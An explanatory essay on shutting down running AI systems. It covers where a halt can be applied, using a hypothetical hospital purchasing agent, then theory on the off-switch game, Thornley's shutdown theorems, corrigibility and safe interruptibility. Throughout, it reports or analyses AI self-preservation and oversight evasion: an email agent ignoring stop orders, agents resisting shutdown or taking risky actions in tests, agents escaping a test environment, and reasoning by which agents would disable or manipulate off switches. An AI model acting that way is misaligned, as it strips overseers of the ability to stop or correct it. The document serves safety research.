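# Suspending a Running AI System: Why a Halt Must Be Possible and How to Build One

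## What it means to halt a running AI system, and why the option is wanted

A halt is any forced stop of a running AI system. Newspapers and legislators call the mechanism a "kill switch," and in 2026 the idea reached the US Congress in bills that would require developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) to keep a way of shutting them down. Public worry is behind much of this. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. They criticize the proposals because nobody has made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, or when it would be justified.

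A working AI system has no single off switch. It is made up of parts, often controlled by several companies, so the first question is what a halt order would shut off.

### The parts of a working agent

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and for a frontier model it takes specialized chips, housed in servers in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. The output is usually text. For example, a model asked to send an email outputs only a request to send it, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery.

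The agent program is ordinary software that calls the model, reads its reply and carries out the requested action through a tool, such as a mail server, a web browser or a company's payment system. To use those tools, the program needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account. The program returns the result of each action to the model as text, the model produces the next request, and the loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An agent is this whole system working on a task.

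Text in which a model resists its own shutdown does nothing until a program executes it. As Perez points out, that program is ordinary software, and ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model writes.

The parts of a running AI system need not be in the same place. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an older design in which the agent ran in the same container (a sealed-off portion of a server) as the user's credentials, so the run ended if the container failed. In the company's newer design, the agent program runs separately from the place where code executes, and the credentials are kept in a third place. A log that can only be added to records every model call, tool call and result, so anyone with the log can reconstruct the run.

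### Suspension, termination and withdrawal

A log of that kind makes it possible to suspend the system, which means halting it while preserving its state so that people can examine the work and perhaps resume it. Termination is a halt after which nobody means to resume. The two can look identical from outside because both may consist of killing a process on a server, but they differ in what survives and what people intend to do with it.

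An agent with saved states must still choose which one to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent editing a document. The agent saves an approved version, then saves an exploratory edit that fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. Starting over would repeat work that people have already approved, while loading the newest save would restore the rejected edit. The sensible choice is to resume from the approved version, provided the approval still holds. Retrying also carries a risk. Reading a file twice is usually harmless, but repeating a tool call that may already have gone through can duplicate the operation, such as making a payment twice.

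Stopping and preserving can also conflict inside the model's servers. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose user changes the instructions halfway. The server has to revoke the old run's authority, meaning the permission for its output to affect the application or the run that replaces it, but keep the processed background material that the new run can reuse. The idea of authority is also useful outside coding, because an agent that is still computing but can no longer affect anything is already stopped for most safety purposes.

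Withdrawal, by contrast, ends users' access to a model but need not stop every copy from running. In the best-known case, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the effect a global kill switch. That was true for customers, but the weights still existed, and Anthropic had restored access by July 1.

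### Six sites of intervention

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent and finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. In the table, the deployer is the organization that puts the agent to work.

| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
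| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the program off from a tool | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The agent program's server | Shuts the program down | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model stays available to others | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model from answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
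| The chips | Denies the system its processors | Present export controls govern who may acquire chips, not what the chips do afterwards | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may not survive | Utility or data center |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) adds the network to this list, since an operator can block a single address or sever many connections at once. It also stresses that a halt at any level can be narrow or broad. Disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a data center are both hardware halts, but they have very different consequences for everyone else.

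Some companies already sell tools for narrow halts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to buy its supplies. The model runs on its developer's servers. The agent program runs on a cloud server that the hospital group rents, and holds credentials for the supplier accounts, the payment system and the stock database. One morning a pharmacist notices that the agent has confused boxes with single units, and the group decides to halt it. By then the agent has sent forty orders to suppliers, and twelve payments are due to go out that evening. The agent has delegated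 two subtasks, a price comparison and a delivery schedule, to other agents that have their own programs and credentials. It has also converted 600 of the 1,200 entries in the stock database to a new supplier's product codes.

If the developer stops the model, the program receives no new instructions, but it may still carry out the last ones it received. The payments still go out on schedule, and the two other agents keep working, perhaps with a different developer's model.

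Revoking the payment credential does more, and the hospital group can do it without anyone's help. Whether this stops the twelve payments depends on where they are waiting, since the bank may still process any it has already accepted. After the payment system refuses it, the program may retry or try to pay the bill through a supplier's website. It can also keep placing orders until someone revokes its ordering credentials.

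Shutting down the program's own server ends the purchasing loop. It also stops the recoding of the database at entry 600, so any other software that reads stock levels now works from a table that mixes two sets of codes. If the cloud service restarts failed programs automatically, as many do, the agent may be running again within a minute.

Halts made closer to the hardware disrupt more unrelated users without being more thorough. The developer could take the model's servers offline, but other customers would lose service along with the hospitals. One set of chips commonly handles requests from many customers, so withholding the chips or cutting power to the building would stop this agent and many unrelated ones. A power cut at the data center that hosts the agent program might also destroy the log showing which forty orders went out.

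After any of these halts, and even after all of them together, the forty orders are still with the suppliers. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping: no halt, at any site, undoes what an agent has already done beyond its own execution environment. Undoing takes separate work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets out what a full rollback involves. The system keeps a record *C* of every action with outside effects since an earlier checkpoint σ₀. To return from the current state σ to σ₀, it restores the saved state and performs the inverse of each action in *C*, where an inverse exists. For the hospital group, cancelling an unshipped order is an inverse, and so is restoring 600 database entries from a backup. A completed payment has one only if the supplier agrees to a refund. (The order in which the group should take its steps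 is a separate problem, on which older industries have a good deal to teach.)

### Why people want a halt within reach

These halts are incomplete, but the alternative is to let the agent continue, and agents act quickly. An agent that places an order every ten seconds will place thirty in the five minutes a buyer needs to check the first.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages in bulk. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she sent instant messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as writing that the deletions ended only when she killed all the processes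 on that machine. She halted the program at its server, after her messages from the phone had only given the model more text to read.

Yue had tested the agent on a small practice inbox, where it did well, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She suspected that the volume of the real inbox made the difference. Testing will always have this weakness, because the real task is larger and stranger than the test. An agent can also drift beyond its assignment through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But an agent can take four steps in seconds, so a warning is little use unless a halt is ready. Some agents may also have an incentive to avoid shutdown, which makes a halt that depends on their cooperation unreliable.

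Some effects cannot be fully reversed. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, an agent that allocates energy diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to return to service. In both cases, nearly all the value of a halt comes from doing it early.

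Early halts seem to be rare. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nothing stopped the system. The figure probably overstates the problem, since a system that someone stopped before it did harm may never enter such a database. Where a stop was possible but absent, and the system was an agent or the harm was physical, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop it, not the legal authority.

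### Why an easy halt is dangerous too

A needless halt also does harm. If the hospital group's agent had been working properly, stopping it would have left wards short of supplies until people resumed the buying by hand, which they might no longer have known how to do. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns businesses that a mandated shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum of service going while an AI system is down, which means having a fallback. Perez finds that no existing law imposes this requirement.

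The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the switch altogether, arguing that it would not fix the problem its proponents worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. These are all worth having, but testing is not enough, since Yue's agent had passed its test. The objection is strongest against broad halts. Suspending one agent with its state intact might cause an hour's delay if the alarm is false, whereas shutting down a data center on the same evidence could itself be a disaster. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want whoever orders a halt to look for the least disruptive one that will end the incident.

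People can also misuse the power to halt an AI system. Rozenshtein describes the June order to Anthropic as a letter without standards, based on disputed technical facts and issued while the company was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. On the least charitable reading, the order was part of a vindictive campaign. Days before the order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism. Impostors are also a danger. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. The system's ability to verify who is ordering a halt therefore matters more when a halt is easy to order.

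Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worries more that a kill switch won't be used when it should be. He tells Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that even where a switch is trivial to build, owners have incentives not to use it, because shutting down a system disrupts operations and hurts them competitively. Both worries can be right, since a rival or an official may be too quick to stop a system that its owner is too slow to stop.

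People also disagree about whether a halt would work. In September 2026, the British government rejected a last-resort shutdown power, and the Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff means unplugging a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. Can anyone stop a capable system, including one that acts to prevent it? If so, how must the mechanism be built to work under pressure without doing more damage than the system it stops? If a government tries to halt a dangerous system and fails, what happens to the people who depend on everything that system can reach?

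## The off-switch game: when an agent gains by letting itself be stopped

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping clever machines in their place by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, which assumes that the machines will let them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) counters this with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so even an agent that is indifferent to its own survival will avoid shutdown if shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, says of a robot on an errand that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He expects machines to preserve themselves "given more or less any definite objective." Conitzer quotes this in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and emphasizes the "more or less,"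 since an agent whose objective is its own shutdown would be an exception.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent's having goals is not enough to show that it would try to preserve itself. An agent may have several goals, and staying in operation can help with one while damaging another, such as respecting what people want. In the cases that worry people most, the agent's continued operation would lead to a catastrophe that would also wreck many of its own goals. Concluding that the agent would resist shutdown even then requires assuming that it gives human welfare little or no weight, or that something else outweighs human welfare.

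Mathematical versions of the argument need strong assumptions as well. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, for example, assume that an agent is equally likely to end up with any reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those reward functions can favor carrying on. Thorstad replies that training constrains behavior in new situations more than this, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an earlier result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with its actual values.

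These objections seem right, and they weaken the claim that resistance is nearly inevitable. But an agent that has a fixed goal and cares about little else still has the incentive Omohundro described. The incentive can be different for an agent that aims to serve people and is unsure what they want.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe that case with a small model. An agent is considering one action, whose value to a human is *U*. The human can tell whether *U* is positive, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent's aim is to do what is best for the human, in the thin sense that it picks whatever option scores highest by its own estimate of *U*. It moves first and has three options:

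- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of *U*;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then permits it, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the agent off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human permits the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average. An agent that decides alone must choose before it knows *U*, so it can expect at most max(E[*U*], 0).

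Suppose the hospital group's purchasing agent is about to move every ward to a new brand of surgical glove. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the change being worth +10, and 0.4 to the gloves tearing, which would make the change worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent instead leaves the off switch with a manager who knows whether the gloves tear, the manager will allow the change if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

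Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the gain from deferring is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The gain equals the smaller of the average benefit from the cases in which *U* is positive (here 6) and the average harm from the cases in which *U* is negative (here 4). The result depends on the agent treating the human's decision as evidence about *U*. If the manager pressed the switch at random half the time, the agent would have no reason to protect the switch, because deferring would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, while acting would be worth 2.

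### Human error and the agent's certainty

Real managers make mistakes, so suppose this one decides wrongly with probability *e* for either kind of gloves. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. The agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4, so in this example it gains by deferring exactly when the manager errs less often than it would.

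The advantage of deferring shrinks as the agent grows more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the gloves are good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so deferring is worse than acting if the manager errs more than one time in a hundred. If the agent is completely certain, acting is worth 10, and deferring is worth less than that unless the manager is perfect. An agent certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring and usually loses something. In the general version of this result, such an agent does best to defer only if the human is perfectly rational.

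That is sometimes how people would want it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also consider a more realistic kind of error, in which people blunder mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

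Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action of value *U*, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the human overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely permission tracks value. The second is what overruling would cost if it had nothing to do with value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

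An agent that is too uncertain about what people want is useless, because it cannot pick a sensible action to propose. The problem is worse when it has many options. Designers therefore need the agent's uncertainty to match what it actually does not know, which is difficult to achieve and even more difficult to check.

### An agent that has stopped learning

If the agent defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants, its incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. The purchasing agent could become nearly certain by reading ten years of complaints about gloves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their model the off switch is the only source of information about what the human wants. An agent with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

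They reply that an agent can know someone's wishes without knowing the facts. It may know exactly how the hospital weighs price against quality and still not know that the glove factory burned down this morning. A person who does know should be able to stop the order. This preserves part of the agent's incentive to let itself be stopped, but only while people know relevant things that it does not. One could add that an agent that had learned human wishes correctly would seldom need stopping, and that the dangerous agent is one that has become certain of something false.

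Carey (2017) works out such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values while working for them. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the agent scores the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The −50 outcome occurs in 5 percent of runs and contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. Since no run can earn more than 2, the human loses overall whatever instructions they give.

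Carey's example does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about human values are sound. But people want an off switch for cases where an assumption like that has failed. Designers could also make the agent uncertain about the reward function, but Carey argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally infeasible. It would be better to depend on one small module that programmers can verify. When Carey hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human's expected gain is 0.9, but the gain disappears again if the agent can find a way to avoid the situations in which the button works.

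### What the agent knows and the human does not

Even an agent with no bug may do better without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives both players private information. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion program was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

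| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the person has to decide without seeing the code. The average payoff from running it is −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0, and always deferring yields an average of 1. The agent does better if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result from old code is −1. This policy yields an average of 7/4, the most the pair can achieve. The best policy therefore has the agent sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the agent wants only what the person wants.

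Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent observes everything the human observes, it never needs to defer. If the human observes everything the agent observes, the agent can always defer without loss. But in some games, giving the human more information makes the agent less deferential. Full reporting solves this problem, because an agent that can pass on everything it has seen can leave every decision to the human. Such reporting is easy with two versions and two kinds of code, but much harder when the agent has made several hundred tool calls and the human has five minutes.

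### Whether the agent wants to know

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether an uncertain agent will want to learn from people at all. The off-switch theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent with a different decision rule, such as giving extra weight to the worst case, may decline free information because it might be misleading. A real machine also cannot be certain that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable and hardware and software both fail.

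Misleading answers are a separate problem. Neth uses Russell's example of a digital assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first and following her answer is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misstates her wishes with probability ε, that second figure falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Rob would still lose nothing by hearing the answer if it could ignore what she said, so an agent can value what people say without being committed to obeying them.

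Rob may be right, since booking serves Alice better if her answers are unreliable and his estimate is good. Neth agrees when Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values exactly, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that a single such failure could be irreversible, and that failures may not be rare, since people misstate their preferences all the time.

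The 1.2 percent is not alarming by itself, because it applies to an agent that is already 90 percent sure and has little to lose if it is wrong. It was also calculated on the assumption that Alice errs equally often whatever the stakes. If people err less when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose, the agent has more reason to defer in the cases that matter. But it is doubtful that overseers of advanced AI would err less in those cases. Conitzer points out that they may find the system hard to judge and, like the owners Vermeer worries about, may be tempted to let it run.

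### Thornley's three theorems

The off-switch game concerns agents that try to serve people. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers useful agents in general. Such an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to design an agent that meets all three conditions.

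In the setting of the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now.
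- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks *X* at least as high as *Y*, and *Y* at least as high as *Z*, it ranks *X* at least as high as *Z*.
- It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a larger chance of *X*, with *Y* as the alternative, to a smaller one.

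Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

The second theorem concerns how often an agent could lack such a preference. It again assumes the first condition and transitivity, and adds completeness, meaning the agent can compare any two options, even if it sometimes ranks them equally. If this agent has no preference between *X* and *Y*, then anything it ranks above *X* it also ranks above *Y*, and likewise for anything it ranks below *X*. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might run for a short or long time and find anything from 0 to 5 facts, and for a given running time it prefers more facts to fewer. Each of the six possible short runs can then tie with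 at most one of the six long runs. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one, and in each of those it has a reason to interfere with the button.

The third theorem shows that an agent may interfere with the button even when doing so takes time and resources. It assumes the same three conditions as the second, and that the agent is indifferent between two runs that achieve the same amount at every step and shut down at the same time. It also assumes that the agent is somewhat patient, meaning that it will give up something now for enough later. Such an agent will accept a loss at an early step to prevent, or to cause, a shutdown at a later one, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. If the fact-finder would rather have 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that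 would keep it from getting the 101.

The trade-off is difficult because discrimination and patience are much of what makes an agent useful. An agent that hardly cared how many facts it found, or never looked beyond the next step, might leave the button alone, but it would not be useful enough to sell. To be sure that a capable agent will not interfere with the button, designers have to make it violate at least one of the conditions. The proposals for doing so, several of which give up completeness, have problems of their own.

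Thorstad thinks the first theorem leaves out the most important fact, that a person has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running and also prefer to stop once someone asks, either because it respects the request or because the request is evidence that something is badly wrong. An agent that respects requests in this way does not meet Thornley's third condition. Thornley does consider training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but nobody can yet tell whether such training has produced a general aversion or a collection of narrow ones, each covering only a trick that the trainers thought of.

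When the request serves as evidence, Thorstad's reply amounts to the off-switch game. In that game, an unpressed button shows that the human approved, but only if the agent waited instead of disabling the switch. Thornley's setting excludes this difference, since the agent's choice there affects only the chance of a press. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formalizes the connection by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the wider family of games that includes the off-switch game. But Carey's and Neth's objections apply to any reply that relies on the agent learning from a request. Such a reply works for an agent that has roughly sound beliefs and thinks the person asking is usually right.

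### What current models do

None of these results shows how a language model will behave, because its design doesn't require it to maximize expected utility or satisfy Thornley's conditions. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, but Thorstad notes that most models in the leading study rarely did, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced the behavior.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) tested 21 models as agents in more ordinary, realistic scenarios, which contained no harmful instructions and always offered a safe way to proceed. Another model judged whether the agent did something risky, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data. Agents took a risky action 15.8 percent of the time when the scenario gave them a motive to resist shutdown. The average over all motives was 20.9 percent, and the temptation to take a shortcut produced the highest rate, 26.0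 percent. The 15.8 percent is the rate of risky actions in the shutdown scenarios, not the rate at which agents refused to shut down.

The ordering is still informative because these agents misbehaved more often to save effort than to preserve themselves. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 seem to have been trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. An agent can be hard to stop because it is pursuing its task. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shutdown figure is relatively low because developers have trained hard against that behavior in particular. If so, Thornley's doubt about narrow aversions applies to the models that did well.

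The models in that study are no longer the most capable, and newer tests have a different limitation. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures whether agents comply with a shutdown request, but not whether they try to prevent one, so an agent that talked its operator out of asking would count as fully compliant.

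## Agents designed to accept shutdown

In the off-switch game, an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want and thinks they judge better than it does. Other researchers have tried to make acceptance part of the agent's goals, so that the agent accepts shutdown even when it is confident and wrong. They call this property corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such an agent lets its creators alter it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs a broken shutdown button or at least tells someone about it.

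For the button alone, they set five requirements. Four match the conditions Thornley later used: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not prevent a press, does not cause one, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. The fifth is that the agent creates other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands. This matters even in ordinary work. The hospital group's purchasing agent, for example, had hired other agents that could keep running after the hospital halted it.

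Soares and colleagues reject penalizing the agent for tampering with the shutdown button, because an agent that still gains by staying on has a reason to search for interference that the penalty's definition misses. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that never has an incentive to interfere.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way to remove the incentive, called utility indifference. The agent has a normal goal, *U*_N, that applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, *U*_S, that applies if somebody does. Unless the two pay the same, the agent has a reason to interfere with the button, as in Thornley's first theorem. If shutdown pays more and the agent cannot reach its own button, it might do something harmful so that its programmers press it. Utility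 indifference adds a payment *f* that closes the gap. For each action *a* that the agent might take beforehand,

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*].

Suppose the agent expects 100 from continuing to work, and shutting down is worth 1 in itself. The payment for shutting down is then 99, so the agent gets 100 either way. If it comes to expect 500 from continuing, the payment rises to 499. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not sacrifice any part of its normal goal to change the chance of a press.

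The agent will not sacrifice anything to keep the button working either. In their example, the agent is about to write the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including a stop function would reduce its score for the work from 100 to 99, and that machinery running on after a press would score −1,000 under *U*_S. With the stop function, the agent gets 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, the compensation for a press rises to 1,100, which cancels the penalty that should have discouraged the damage, and the agent gets 100 either way. It therefore leaves the function out.

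The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange behavior. For example, it might get a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. No press is then worth 10, and the compensating reward makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. In a more serious setting, the same reasoning could lead it to take wild gambles and get itself shut down after every result but the best.

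The details of the compensation also matter. Carey examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect at the moment it reaches the button. That agent may still avoid situations in which someone could press the button, or modify itself so that it has no button.

Later designs fix some of these problems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference. Like utility indifference, it removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but it also gives the agent a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid creating agents that would ignore the instruction. It is unclear whether any design meets all five requirements. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents agents that are supposed to satisfy all five and one more, yet *Human Control* concludes four years later that no algorithm does. *Corrigibility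 Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) modifies any goal so that the agent acts as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. Hudson's method needs an extension to cover new agents, which utility indifference also had trouble with.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent that learns by trial and error also learns from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is then worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody meant to teach it that. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

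Their solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior, and not as an event in the world. Whether the robot then ignores interruptions depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which yields a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, they move the estimate toward a target:

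- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in *s*′;
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action that the robot really takes next.

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. When the operator forces the robot to stop, the forced action enters Sarsa's target and lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning uses the best action whether or not the robot takes it, so the interruption does not bias the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

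"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives a small example in which ordinary Sarsa learns to avoid interruption. One route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts the agent, and another, where interruptions never happen, is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time on the better route, that route's value falls below 1.75. Sarsa then settles on the worse route and never goes back to where people could interrupt it.

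The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and keeps exploring forever. Constant interruptions could prevent that exploration, so the button must sometimes have no effect early in training, and the chance that it works approaches certainty only with time. An unreliable button is tolerable in a simulation but not in a factory. Orseau and Armstrong also do not know whether the method extends to policy-search algorithms, which adjust behavior directly without first estimating the value of each action. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses algorithms of this kind.

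Even where the guarantee holds, the agent behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to leave its work in a safe state. If a shutdown were scheduled for two every morning, people would want the agent to prepare for it. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, so the agent does not rank some outcomes against each other. For example, an agent that collects coins until someone stops it prefers five coins to three if it will be stopped on Monday either way. But it has no preference between five coins with a stop on Monday and three with a stop on Tuesday, and raising the five to six does not create one. If the agent instead ranked those two outcomes equally, the extra coin would make it prefer the Monday stop.

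Suppose an agent will have five coins if it is stopped on Monday and nine if it is stopped on Tuesday, and the two days are equally likely. It can spend one coin to interfere with the shutdown button, which raises the chance of lasting until Tuesday to 90 percent. An agent that maximizes its average number of coins would interfere, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6, and leaving the button alone is worth 7. Thornley's agent compares the options one day at a time. Interfering leaves it with one coin fewer whichever day the stop comes, so it refuses, no matter how much interfering would shift the odds. Thornley calls this neutrality and proves that it follows from same-length preferences together with some other conditions.

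Neutrality keeps the agent from interfering with shutdown only when interfering requires a sacrifice. If delaying shutdown requires none, the agent may or may not do it, and if the delay also brings in more coins on each day, the agent will do it. An agent that lacks a preference between options also chooses between them at random. That would be dangerous if the agent knew for certain that one action leads to an early stop and another to a late one, so Thornley relies on real agents being uncertain about what their actions will lead to.

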